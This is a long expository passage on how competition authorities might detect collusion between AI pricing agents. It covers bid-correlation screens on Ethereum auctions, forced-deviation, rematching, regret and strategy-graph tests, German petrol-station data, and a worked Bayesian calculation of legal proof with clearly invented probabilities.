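The downward trend is better established than most of the individual figures. Xu and colleagues calculate that a trend this strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand experiments. They suggest regulators could consider requiring higher temperatures. However, bids also became more erratic as the temperature rose, which could be costly for anyone relying on the agent.

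This experiment may understate how much a shared model matters for posted prices, because correlation measures whether bids rise and fall together and ignores whether their usual levels match. In Lee's markets, all the Gemini sellers opened at one price and all the Claude sellers at another. If sellers opened at the same price and never changed it, their prices would be identical, but a correlation could not detect that. The grinder shops' prices hardly moved all year, so a common starting point is a more serious explanation than the small correlations suggest.

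### How alike separate bidders already are

Competition authorities sometimes use statistical screens to pick out pairs of firms whose bids look suspiciously similar. Xu and colleagues prove that an audit of a single agent's prices can miss coordination between agents. Comparing two firms' bids avoids that problem, but the authority then has to know how similar honest firms' bids normally are.

Xu and colleagues studied auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. The data covered 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. As in the experiment, the researchers removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and correlated the rest.

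Many pairs of builders remained very similar. To flag no more than 5 per cent of the pairs that Xu and colleagues treated as honest, a screen needed a correlation threshold between +0.50 and +0.81. The threshold was +0.81 after they removed pairs of identities known to belong to one operator, an arrangement that is lawful and common in this market. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, on the assumption that those builders shared equipment. If some of those builders were separate competitors, +0.50 is too low. Both thresholds could also be too high, because nobody has established that all the remaining pairs were innocent.

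More data did not solve the problem. The researchers took 55 pairs of builders that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and compared small samples of their auctions with samples thirty times as large. With the larger samples, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the correlation among the most similar builders only fell from 0.910 to 0.893. The similarity was therefore a lasting feature of the market rather than a statistical accident.

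Five pairs of identities each belonged to a single operator, and a company that bids under two names is not conspiring with anyone. The two identities in a pair had correlations as high as 0.992 and rarely outbid each other, which would look like a conspiracy to anyone who assumed they were rivals.

A correlation of 0.053 would be far too weak for such a screen to detect. But the two results come from different settings, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Ethereum builders do not run language models. Another market might have more varied bidders and allow a lower threshold. An authority screening pricing agents would have to measure what is normal in the market it is investigating.

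### Counting decision-makers

Because lawful common ownership and conspiracy looked the same in the auction data, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the bidders' shares. The index is 1 for a single bidder, 0.5 for two equal bidders and 0.25 for four. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same score.

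Ethereum auctions on a single day seemed to have dozens of competitors but were highly concentrated. The 40 bidding identities produced a concentration index of 0.0655, based on their shares of leading bids, which is equivalent to about fifteen equal bidders. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 units and raised the index to 0.2277, equivalent to just over four equal bidders. Also grouping identities whose bids were very similar left 20 units and raised the index to 0.2782, equivalent to fewer than four.

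Counting operators is also prone to error. At a correlation threshold of 0.80, the researchers' method found 23 of the 24 pairs of identities known to share an operator, but it also flagged about 5 per cent of the other pairs, and all 24 known pairs came from only six operators. At a threshold of 0.90, grouping by behaviour alone split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the records listed separately. Those two accounted for 17.5 per cent of the leading bids, so such a mistake could badly distort the result. The researchers recommend combining behaviour with ownership records, but the records cover only builders that have won an auction.

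The proposal fits a long-standing aim of antitrust law. In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit said the law exists to preserve "independent centers of decision-making", a phrase from a 1984 Supreme Court decision. The court thought the guests had described a single decision-maker setting prices for most of the market.

It is less clear whether two shops that rent the same language model count as one decision-maker or two. Counting by owner gives two, since each owner can change the instructions or switch the agent off, while counting by model gives one. However, agents built on the same model hardly moved together in the auction experiment. The better answer depends on how much each owner's instructions affect the price. If the agents would charge 1.92 under almost any ordinary instructions, the owners have very little part in the pricing decision.

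A lower count of decision-makers would make the match at 1.92 less surprising, since one decision-maker can easily charge the same price in two shops. The match would then be weaker evidence that the owners had agreed, even if buyers turned out to have much less competition than they thought.

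## Tests of how an agent responds to its rivals

An investigator who has a copy of shop B's agent can find out what it would have charged if shop A had cut its price in March. She changes only shop A's price in the inputs, runs the copy again and records the price it sets.

For the June week, she can give the agent the prices from June and shop B's usual cost. If it still charges 1.60, it was reacting to shop A's cut. If it stays at 1.92, it was passing on the supplier's discount.

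Researchers have developed several tests of this kind. Some need a working copy of the software, and others need only records.

| Test | What the investigator needs | What the test produces | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation | Working copies of both agents | The rival's prices after a cut, and whether the cut paid | Independent behaviour, if the rival responds |
| Rematching | Copies of agents from several pairs | Prices against an unfamiliar rival | A high price that each agent would charge against anyone, if prices collapse |
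| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and pricing probabilities | The profit it gave up per round | Restraint that depends on how rivals will react, if little profit was lost |
| Strategy graph | Each agent's price in every possible situation | A map of how prices move after any disturbance | Independent behaviour, if an agent's price varies with its rival's |
| Adoption comparison | Prices from many local markets | The change in margins as sellers adopt software | Software that helps each seller separately, if margins rise only when all adopt |

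### Forced deviations

To force a deviation, the investigator copies both agents, switches off their learning and lets their prices settle. She then overrides one agent's price for a single round, after which both agents set prices by their own rules again.

The three-price game that Eschenbaum and Meylahn analysed makes a simple example. Each shop can charge 1.473 (the competitive price), 1.925 (the monopoly price) or 1.699 (the midpoint). In one of the stable outcomes they illustrate, both shops charge 1.925 if last round's prices were both 1.925 or both 1.473. After any other pair of prices, both charge 1.473. Forcing shop A to cut its price in round 2 produces the following:

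| Round | Shop A's price | Shop B's price | Shop A's profit | Its profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 2 (forced) | 1.699 | 1.925 | 0.410 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| 4 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Shop A gains 0.073 in round 2 and loses 0.115 in round 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is about 0.036 worse off, and the cut would be profitable only if its discount factor were below 0.63. If shop B's agent had followed the handbook, it would have stayed at 1.925 in round 3.

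If the agents have to keep learning during the test, the investigator also needs a control, a second pair of copies whose prices she leaves alone, because learning can itself make prices rise and fall. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand from past data and maximise only their current profit, so neither has a punishment strategy. Their prices still climb to collusive levels from time to time, then fall back to competitive ones. An investigator reading the price log could mistake each fall for a price war.

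A forced cut also takes customers from shop B, and an agent that ignores its rivals may still react to losing sales. To tell whether B's agent is reacting to the price or to the lost sales, the investigator can show it the lower price while feeding it its usual sales figures. An agent that tracks only its own profits, like the coupled learners described earlier, would then have nothing to react to.

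The test is better at detecting a response than at explaining one. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) overrode trained agents' prices and averaged the response over 80 training runs. It reports that earlier studies interpreted the rival's price drop as punishment. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-round cut can lose money even when a longer plan would be profitable, so an unprofitable cut does not prove a stable reward-and-punishment scheme. Averages over many runs have another drawback in court because they describe a training method rather than the particular agent in the case.

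The test can also miss high prices. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, the seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution would not respond to a forced price cut.

### Rematching

Rematching pairs an agent with a rival that it did not train against. Suppose shop A keeps the rule from the example above, but shop B uses a version of it built around the middle price. Shop B charges 1.699 if last round's prices were both 1.699 or both 1.473, and otherwise 1.473. The collusion index would be 1 if both shops used A's rule and 0.70 if both used B's.

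When the two rules are paired, prices cycle endlessly. After a round in which both shops charge 1.473, shop A raises its price to 1.925 and shop B to 1.699. Under each rule, the other shop's price counts as a deviation, so both return to 1.473 and the cycle repeats. The index falls to 0.40, and shop A earns slightly less than it would under ordinary competition.

Trained learners also coordinate poorly with rivals they did not train with. Eschenbaum and Meylahn formed 500 new pairs from Q-learners that had trained in separate runs, and let each pair play 1,000 rounds without further learning. The average index was 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the original pairs. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found that high prices consistently broke down in such tests because the learners had adapted too closely to one rival. Further training did not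 restore high prices in their experiments, but Calvano and colleagues found that their rematched learners recovered quickly.

If prices collapse after a change of rival, the investigator can rule out a handbook rule, which would produce the same price against any rival. If prices stay high, the agents may be independent, they may be copies of one program, or their designers may have limited what they could learn. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that restricting the strategies available to a learner can make collusion survive a change of rival. They warn that firms could train their algorithms separately and coordinate only on such design choices. That coordination would be between people, so the evidence of it would be in their correspondence.

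Nobody has established a cutoff or an error rate for this test. The two groups in the 2026 experiment overlap, since the least collusive original pair had an index of 0.13, slightly below the average for the rematched pairs.

### Calibrated regret

A regret audit works from a seller's own records and doesn't need the software. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, group the rounds by the price that the seller charged. For each group, they look for the replacement price that would have earned the most in those rounds if every rival's price had stayed the same. The seller's calibrated regret is the average gain from making all the replacements:

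calibrated regret = (total gain from the best replacement for each price) / number of rounds

Suppose both grinder shops charge 1.925 in eight rounds out of ten and 1.473 in the other two, with the same three prices available:

| Shop A's price | Rounds | Profit per round | Best replacement | Profit with replacement | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 8 | 0.337 | 1.699 | 0.410 | 0.580 |
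| 1.473 | 2 | 0.223 | None | 0.223 | 0 |

Shop A's calibrated regret is 0.580 / 10, or 0.058 a round. If both shops had charged 1.473 throughout, it would have been zero.

The simpler regret measure described earlier, which considers only replacing all of a seller's prices with a single one, can miss collusion by a seller with private information. In an example from the 2024 paper, where buyers value each product at between 0 and 1, a seller can recognise buyers with low valuations. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret counts the gain from replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60, which would have raised profit to about 0.191. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove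 that even without private information, both sellers can pass the simpler test while charging more than in any competitive equilibrium for a substantial share of the rounds.

Low calibrated regret is attractive as a definition of non-collusion because a seller can achieve it alone, whatever its rivals do. A seller with low regret is already responding almost as profitably as it can to the market it faces. Shop A has high regret at 1.925 because the calculation leaves out retaliation. It counts the full gain from a price cut, even though shop A may have kept its price up because shop B might respond. The definition therefore rules out both tacit collusion and cartels, and is much stricter than Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

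High regret does not prove collusion, since a badly designed algorithm can also produce it. Hartline points out that a seller who deliberately leads prices upwards looks the same as one who charges a high price out of ignorance. Hartline and colleagues accept that incompetent sellers would fail the audit, but argue that this does little harm because good pricing algorithms are readily available. That argument may justify a new regulation, but a court looking for an agreement can't treat incompetence as consent to one.

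The audit catches the lottery seller that a forced deviation would miss. That seller earned about 0.37 a round while its rival charged just under 1, so it could have made every sale at a price close to 1. Its regret is therefore about 0.63 a round. The rival would pass the audit because its regret is low.

#### Estimating sales that never happened

A log doesn't record what a shop would have sold at prices it didn't charge. To estimate those sales, the auditor needs to know how likely the agent was to choose each price in each round. If the agent had a 10 per cent chance of charging 1.699 and did so, the auditor multiplies that round's sales by ten. In rounds when it charged something else, the auditor enters zero for 1.699. These estimates are right on average only if the agent sometimes charges each price.

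The 2025 version of the audit relaxes that requirement. If an agent never charges a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it does use. This is the most it could have sold, because demand doesn't rise with price. Missing data therefore raise a seller's estimated regret, and the seller has to produce enough evidence to bring it down.

The authority chooses a regret level r and an error rate α. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with a probability of at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. There is no guarantee for sellers in between. If k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price and π the smallest probability the agent gives to any price it uses, the guarantee holds once:

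number of rounds ≥ 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (kP / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

With the three grinder prices, r = 0.025, α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, the formula gives about 76 million rounds, which would take 145 years for a shop that repriced every minute. That number is always enough, but fewer rounds may do in practice. Hartline and colleagues used a million rounds in their simulations and consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

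#### When the authority does not know the seller's costs

The audit's known weakness is that a high price looks competitive if the seller's costs are high. Shop A's true cost is 1.00, but if it were about 1.53, charging 1.925 would be shop A's best response to shop B's 1.925. If the authority considers a cost of 1.53 plausible, the audit will find no regret at the monopoly price.

Hartline and colleagues produced such a false negative with Q-learners that had no memory of past prices. The two sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and they usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would have charged in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail the test if the authority knew its cost and pass if the authority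 thought 0.30 possible. The algorithm had not been given a false cost. Supplier invoices would show the true cost of a coffee grinder, and the paper suggests that software vendors could be required to log the costs that sellers enter.

The audit can also miss agents that coordinate through a shared source of randomness. Xu and colleagues found in simulations that such bidders had no more regret than honest bidders with equally noisy bids, so a threshold loose enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the coordinating ones.

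### Strategy graphs

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose mapping how two agents would respond to every possible pair of last-round prices. The investigator freezes both agents and records each agent's next price after each pair. Each pair is a point on the map, with an arrow to the pair that the agents would charge next. The three-price game has nine points, and the fifteen-price market used to train Q-learners has 225. Each point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so following the arrows always leads to an attractor, which is a single point or a loop where prices settle.

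The map looks different when punishment holds prices up. Suppose both shops charge 1.473 whatever happened last round. All nine points then lead straight to the competitive price. Under the rule from the forced-deviation example, seven points lead first to the punishment prices (both at 1.473) and only then to 1.925. Three measurements capture the difference:

| Measurement | Always 1.473 | Punish, then return to 1.925 |
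|---|---|---|
| Points that lead directly to the attractor, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Largest number of points whose route passes through one point outside the attractor | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The second measurement, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn call maximum betweenness, detects a bottleneck. Across the 101 stable pairs of strategies in the three-price game, its correlation with the collusion index is 0.94. An investigator can calculate all three measurements without knowing demand, costs or even which prices are high.

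Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the fifteen-price market, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the bottleneck, −0.67 with direct entries to the attractor and 0.57 with the average number of steps. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for a little under half of the variation, so the map is a useful guide to collusion but would misclassify many pairs. The map is most informative for patient learners. The bottleneck correlation was 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 0.06 at 0.1, where hardly any pair kept prices high.

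Nobody has set a threshold for these measurements, so they have no error rates yet, but two kinds of error are already apparent. One is false alarms, which the rematched pairs produce. Their prices were close to competitive, yet an average of 89 out of a possible 224 points in their maps still passed through one bottleneck, a pattern left over from training with other partners.

The method also misses permanent punishment. Under the grim trigger, two shops at the monopoly price of 1.925 stay there, while every other point on the map leads to 1.473 for good. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the largest connected part of the map, which leaves out the monopoly price and so looks just like competition. Of the 28 stable pairs that they class as competitive, 27 have a collusive price that the method misses in this way. Trained learners rarely behaved like this, but a programmer could write a grim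 trigger in a few lines. An investigator who also knew the current prices would see that the shops were charging the monopoly price.

The answers used to build the map can also show whether shop B's agent responds to shop A's last price at all. If the agent charges the same price after every price that shop A might have charged, it isn't responding to that price.

### Petrol stations in Germany

None of these tests shows what happens when real sellers adopt pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The stations have to disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed price data, but no public record showed which stations used the software.

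Adoption of algorithmic pricing was inferred from sudden changes in a petrol station's behaviour. The measures were how often the station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

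Stations that adopt algorithmic pricing may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent.

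The differences between local markets are more informative than the average. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins in those markets rose by almost 40 per cent relative to markets where no station adopted it. A notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, for a talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

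If the software had simply improved each station's forecasts of demand, a station without rivals should have benefited, and so should a lone adopter in a market of two. The pattern therefore counts against independent behaviour. When all the stations in a market had adopted, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Some increase in speed was to be expected, because speed of response was one of the signs used to identify adopters, but that doesn't obviously explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts.

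A shared vendor is another possible explanation. The economist Joseph Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov could not observe which program each station used, and they recommend that authorities take a census of the software. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. Margins could rise by the same amount whether stations bought separate programs or relied on one vendor.

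### Access, retraining and randomness

To rerun an agent, an investigator needs the version that set the prices. An interface that returns a price for each query is enough to build a strategy graph, so the owner can keep the source code and training data private. But the investigator must verify that the agent behind the interface is the one the shop used. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that someone can hide misconduct from a test. They also cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none.

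The number of possible situations grows quickly with the agents' memory and the number of sellers. If two agents in the fifteen-price market remember two rounds instead of one, there are 50,625 situations to check, and with three agents there are more than 11 million. An investigator can test a sample, but may miss the few situations in which an agent punishes a rival.

Retraining an agent doesn't replace a missing copy of it, because a second agent trained from the same code may behave differently. Frick found that neural-network learners reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learners only in some runs. If the agent keeps learning, a saved copy shows only what it was like on the day it was saved. A shop that expects a dispute would therefore have to save its agent regularly, along with the data the agent was receiving.

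Language models are also harder to test because they can give different prices for identical inputs. Suppose an agent's price varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its response to a rival's price cut of 0.10 is 0.01 one round later, about what Fish and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. An investigator would need about 390 runs with the cut and 390 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that response. She would also need the agent's notes from that point in the log, since they affect the next price, and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

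### Why a response does not reveal an agreement

An investigator with good access could show that shop B's agent lowers its price when shop A does, even when B's own cost and sales stay the same. That would rule out the handbook and the supplier's discount as explanations. The behaviour would be interdependent, but there might still be no agreement.

Suppose the owners of the two grinder shops met and agreed to install the three-price rule. In another town, two owners who have never been in contact each installed the same rule because each had worked out that it would be profitable if the other did likewise. All four programs are identical, so a forced cut costs the same 0.036 in both towns, and the regret and strategy graph are also the same. Rerunning the software would not distinguish the towns, because they differ in how the owners chose the rule.

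Giving an agent the chance to offer a discount its rivals can't detect seems to be a way to distinguish fear of retaliation from a sense of obligation, since an agent that only feared retaliation would have no reason to withhold the discount. But a Q-learner has no entry in its table for such a discount, so it can't be tested this way without retraining. A language model could respond to a description of the discount. If it refused to offer it, it might be treating restraint as an obligation, or it might doubt that the discount would stay secret. Even if it clearly treated restraint as an obligation, the reason could be instructions that one owner wrote without consulting the other.

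Agents can also carry out an agreement without responding to each other, which leaves these tests nothing to detect. Two owners who trusted each other could agree to program their agents to charge 1.92 whatever happened. Shop B's agent would then ignore a forced cut and keep the same price when rematched with any rival, just as it would if the shop followed the handbook. The regret audit would show that each shop was giving up profit, but it would show the same for two independent shops with a badly chosen rule.

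Competition authorities already treat such tests as one part of an investigation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reports in *AI and collusion* (2026) that it is screening for algorithmic collusion, has the expertise to examine algorithmic systems, and uses these methods alongside legal and economic analysis. In the grinder case, a positive result would give investigators a reason to ask who chose the agents' rules and whether the two owners had discussed them.

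## How strong the inference can be: a worked calculation

When shop B's agent responds to a forced price cut, independent behaviour becomes a poor explanation of the grinder prices. Whether an agreement is a better explanation depends on how often the same response would occur without one. The legal inference therefore requires comparing how probable the evidence would be under independent behaviour, tacit collusion and an agreement.

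The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for updating such a comparison. The odds after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. With A for agreement, T for tacit collusion, E for the evidence and a bar for "given":

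P(A | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | T)] × [P(A) / P(T)]

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however rare or striking the evidence is.

Kovacic and colleagues used this rule to rank plus factors, and called the likelihood ratio a factor's "strength". In one illustration, the starting chance of a cartel is 25 per cent, and market shares are stable in two thirds of cartels but only one fifth of other markets. Stable shares therefore have a strength of about 3.3 and raise the chance of a cartel to 53 per cent. But they compare explicit collusion only with its absence, which groups sellers who ignore each other with sellers who watch each other closely. Evidence can then look strong because independent sellers rarely produce it, even if tacitly colluding sellers produce it routinely.

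### The grinder shops in numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the prices, an investigator gives independent behaviour a 60 per cent chance, interdependent behaviour 30 per cent and agreement 10 per cent. She then learns four facts in turn. For each fact, she estimates how probable it is under each explanation, given what she already knows. She multiplies each explanation's current probability by that estimate, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

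| Evidence | Probability if independent | If interdependent | If agreed | Chances afterwards (independent : interdependent : agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 60 : 30 : 10 |
| Matching prices of 1.92 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 15 : 60 : 25 |
| Punishment after a forced cut | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2 : 72 : 26 |
| Same underlying model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4 : 70 : 26 |
| Message between the owners | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1 : 12 : 87 |

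Matching prices are ten times as likely under an agreement as under independent behaviour, but they are only 1.25 times as likely under an agreement as under tacit collusion. The probability of a match under an agreement is no higher than 0.50 because conspirators may avoid an obvious match. Kaplow (2011) points out in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* that firms that meet secretly to rig bids usually choose a low bidder in advance and have the others submit higher but plausible bids.

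An expert could truthfully testify that independent shops would match like this only 5 per cent of the time. A juror who concluded that the chance of an agreement was 95 per cent would commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. In the example, the chance of an agreement at that point is 25 per cent.

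The forced price cut nearly rules out independent behaviour. The remaining 0.10 allows for errors, such as mistaking a reaction to lost sales for a reaction to the rival's price. The test slightly favours tacit collusion over agreement, because owners who trusted each other might have told their agents to charge 1.92 whatever happened. Even if independent agents never failed the test, the chance of an agreement would be 27 per cent. Sethi argues that courts can solve the problem of proof by inspecting algorithms or running them in simulations. That may work for telling coordinated pricing from independent pricing, but it hardly helps to tell tacit collusion from an agreement.

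Discovering that both agents run on the same model doubles the odds that they acted independently, since a shared model could have produced the match. The odds would be the same if the investigator had known about the model from the start, because she would have put the probability of a match between independent shops at 0.10 instead of 0.05.

The message is a text that shop A's owner sent to shop B's owner shortly before both prices reached 1.92: "No sense in either of us cutting prices." Shop B's owner did not reply. Most conspirators would avoid sending such a text, so its probability under an agreement is only 0.20, but that is still 20 times its probability under either lawful explanation. The three pieces of evidence about the software are together only 1.09 times as likely under an agreement as under tacit collusion. The message alone would have raised the chance of an agreement from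 10 to 69 per cent.

The message matters because it went to the rival. Suppose shop A's owner had instead sent her own staff a memo telling them not to start a price war. If the probability of such a memo were 0.02 under independent behaviour, 0.20 under tacit collusion and 0.25 under an agreement, the final chance of an agreement would have been 31 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the probability of an agreement had started at 1 per cent, with independent behaviour still twice as likely as tacit collusion, it would have ended at 38 per cent. If it had started at 30 per cent, it would have ended at 96 per cent. With the original starting probabilities, the result would fall from 87 to 63 per cent if the text were only five times as likely under an agreement.

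Under Kaplow's paradox of proof, evidence that coordination is easy can lower the starting odds of an agreement, although it raises them in markets where coordination had seemed nearly impossible. If the investigator learned that grinder shops could coordinate very easily and changed her starting chances to 30, 65 and 5, the final chance of an agreement would fall from 87 to 62 per cent. In a related argument in the text-messaging case, Posner doubted that the carriers would have risked prosecution to fix the price of single messages, which brought in a small and shrinking part of their revenue.

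Easy coordination doesn't justify discounting the text as well. The text is still 20 times as likely with an agreement as without one, unless owners who collude tacitly in such markets also tend to send each other texts like it. *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* reports that judges nevertheless discount circumstantial evidence in markets where coordination is easy.

### Evidence that shares a cause

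Suppose the two agents also price nine other products, and all ten prices match. An investigator who treated the ten matches as separate evidence would multiply by 0.05, 0.40 and 0.50 ten times. The chance of an agreement would rise to 76 per cent without any message, and the chance of independent behaviour would fall almost to zero. But if one shared model sets all ten prices the same way, the first match makes the other nine almost certain under every explanation. The chance of an agreement should then stay close to 25 per cent.

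Courts have made this mistake with people. In a 1964 Los Angeles robbery case, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and calculated a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. In England, a paediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for the deaths of Sally Clark's two sons. A shared genetic or environmental cause could have made the second death much more likely after the first. An appeal court later overturned her murder conviction.

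The remedy is to ask how probable each new fact is given the earlier ones. Kovacic and colleagues calculate that, starting from even odds, four independent plus factors with a strength of 2 each are enough to raise the probability of collusion above 90 per cent. If all four had a single cause and always appeared together, they would count as one factor, and the probability would be only 67 per cent.

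Judges can also give evidence too little weight. Leslie's *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) criticises federal courts that take each piece of evidence separately and give it no weight because it can't prove a conspiracy by itself. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *01-3565 In re High Fructose Corn Syrup Antitrust Litigation* (2002) quotes an appeals court that corrected a trial judge for this mistake, though the court agreed that no single item was sufficient.

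### Screening many markets

A competition authority that screens many markets has to consider how rare unlawful agreements are. Suppose it tests 1,000 markets without an unlawful agreement and 10 with one. If the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the first group and correctly flags 8 of the second, it produces 50 false alarms and 8 detections. Only 8 of the 58 flagged markets, or about 14 per cent, have an unlawful agreement. Ignoring the starting odds of 1 to 100 is called the base-rate fallacy.

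The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.8 per cent for half the flagged markets to be unlawful. If a second test had the first test's original error rates, and the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, 72 per cent of the markets that failed both would be unlawful. But if a shared model had caused the false alarms, the wrongly flagged markets would probably fail the second test too.

Tacit collusion, which is lawful, makes screening harder still. A test for punishment might wrongly flag 5 per cent of markets with independent sellers and correctly detect interdependence in 80 per cent of markets with tacit collusion. If 200 of the 1,000 lawful markets had tacit collusion, the test would flag 160 of them and 40 of the other 800. Fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged markets would then contain an agreement.

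If the investigator found the grinder shops through such a screen, a starting chance of 10 per cent would be too high unless she had another reason to suspect them. She also couldn't count the matching prices twice, first as the reason for choosing the shops and then as evidence against them.

Searching a DNA database raises a similar problem, but a crime-scene trace has one source, so each person the search eliminates makes the remaining match more incriminating. In contrast, ruling out an agreement among kettle sellers does not make one among grinder sellers more likely.

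### From complaint to verdict

Courts describe the proof they need in words, so there is no official cutoff to compare with the 26 or 87 per cent. Under the plausibility test in *Twombly*, the facts in a complaint must create a reasonable expectation that the defendants' files will contain evidence of an agreement. Souter wrote that this was not a "probability requirement". A Harvard Law Review comment, *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), argues that the U.S. Supreme Court effectively added a probability requirement two years later, despite denying it.

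The text-messaging plaintiffs passed this test by alleging more than parallel prices. They said the carriers had exchanged price information at trade-association meetings and had all abruptly switched from varied pricing structures to a uniform one before raising prices by a third.

At summary judgment, the outcome depends on the comparison with tacit collusion. Posner listed possible signs of express collusion, including rigid market shares and a surge in non-price competition, but said they were consistent with tacit collusion too. The evidence about the software in the grinder case is also consistent with both. Kovacic and colleagues suggest a more lenient test, under which the evidence only has to raise the chance of collusion above its baseline. Their baseline already includes parallel prices, so the buyers would pass by only half a percentage point, with the chance of collusion rising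 from 25.0 to 25.5 percent. Posner would probably have called that evidence "equally consistent" with lawful conduct.

The owner's text gives the buyers a much better chance of reaching a civil trial, where they must show that an agreement is more likely than not. In a case about chocolate prices, the federal court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania (2014) used that phrase even at summary judgment, without giving a number. A criminal jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror could reasonably hesitate if there is roughly one chance in eight that the owners never agreed.

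### Objections to proof by probability

Many legal scholars deny that a high enough probability is sufficient proof. In one of their best-known examples, a bus injures a woman in a town where one company owns 80 per cent of the buses. That company is probably responsible, yet most people think she should not win on the percentage alone. In another, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid, so a spectator chosen at random probably got in without paying, but it would still be odd to hold that spectator liable.

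The same objection would apply if economists found that 60 per cent of markets with two pricing agents and monopoly prices involved an agreement. Buyers could present that figure against any two shops in such a market, whatever their owners had done. A verdict based on it would also give owners little reason to obey the law, because those who had never agreed would be just as liable as those who had.

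Some defenders of probabilistic proof reply that such a statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would be the same whether or not these owners agreed. But Christian Dahlman argues that under plausible assumptions the ratio is well above 1. Another reply is that thin evidence should lower the probability, since a conscientious plaintiff would have looked for more. This doesn't help with the rodeo, where there is nothing more to find, but it works well for the shops, where lawyers can question the owners and search their messages. A bolder reply is that people are wrong to prefer traditional evidence, because eyewitnesses are so often mistaken. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based on a DNA match alone. The objection is much stronger against a screening result than against the text, which is evidence about what one of these owners did.

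A more practical difficulty is estimating the numbers. Kovacic and colleagues warn against using prosecuted cartels, which provide no data on lawful markets and may not resemble cartels that escaped detection. The numbers also vary by industry. For example, machines that make linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, run at one speed almost all year, so their owners' shares of production stay stable without collusion. The most important ratio is also the least known. According to Kaplow, economists have studied for decades whether sellers are coordinating, but know little about whether they could have done so without forbidden communication.

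Trying a range of values shows which conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. In the example, the software evidence does not distinguish an agreement from tacit collusion under any reasonable starting odds, because its ratio is so close to 1. The 87 per cent figure is far less certain, partly because it depends on which markets the investigator uses to set the starting odds. Agreements may be more common among all two-seller markets than among those that use pricing software.

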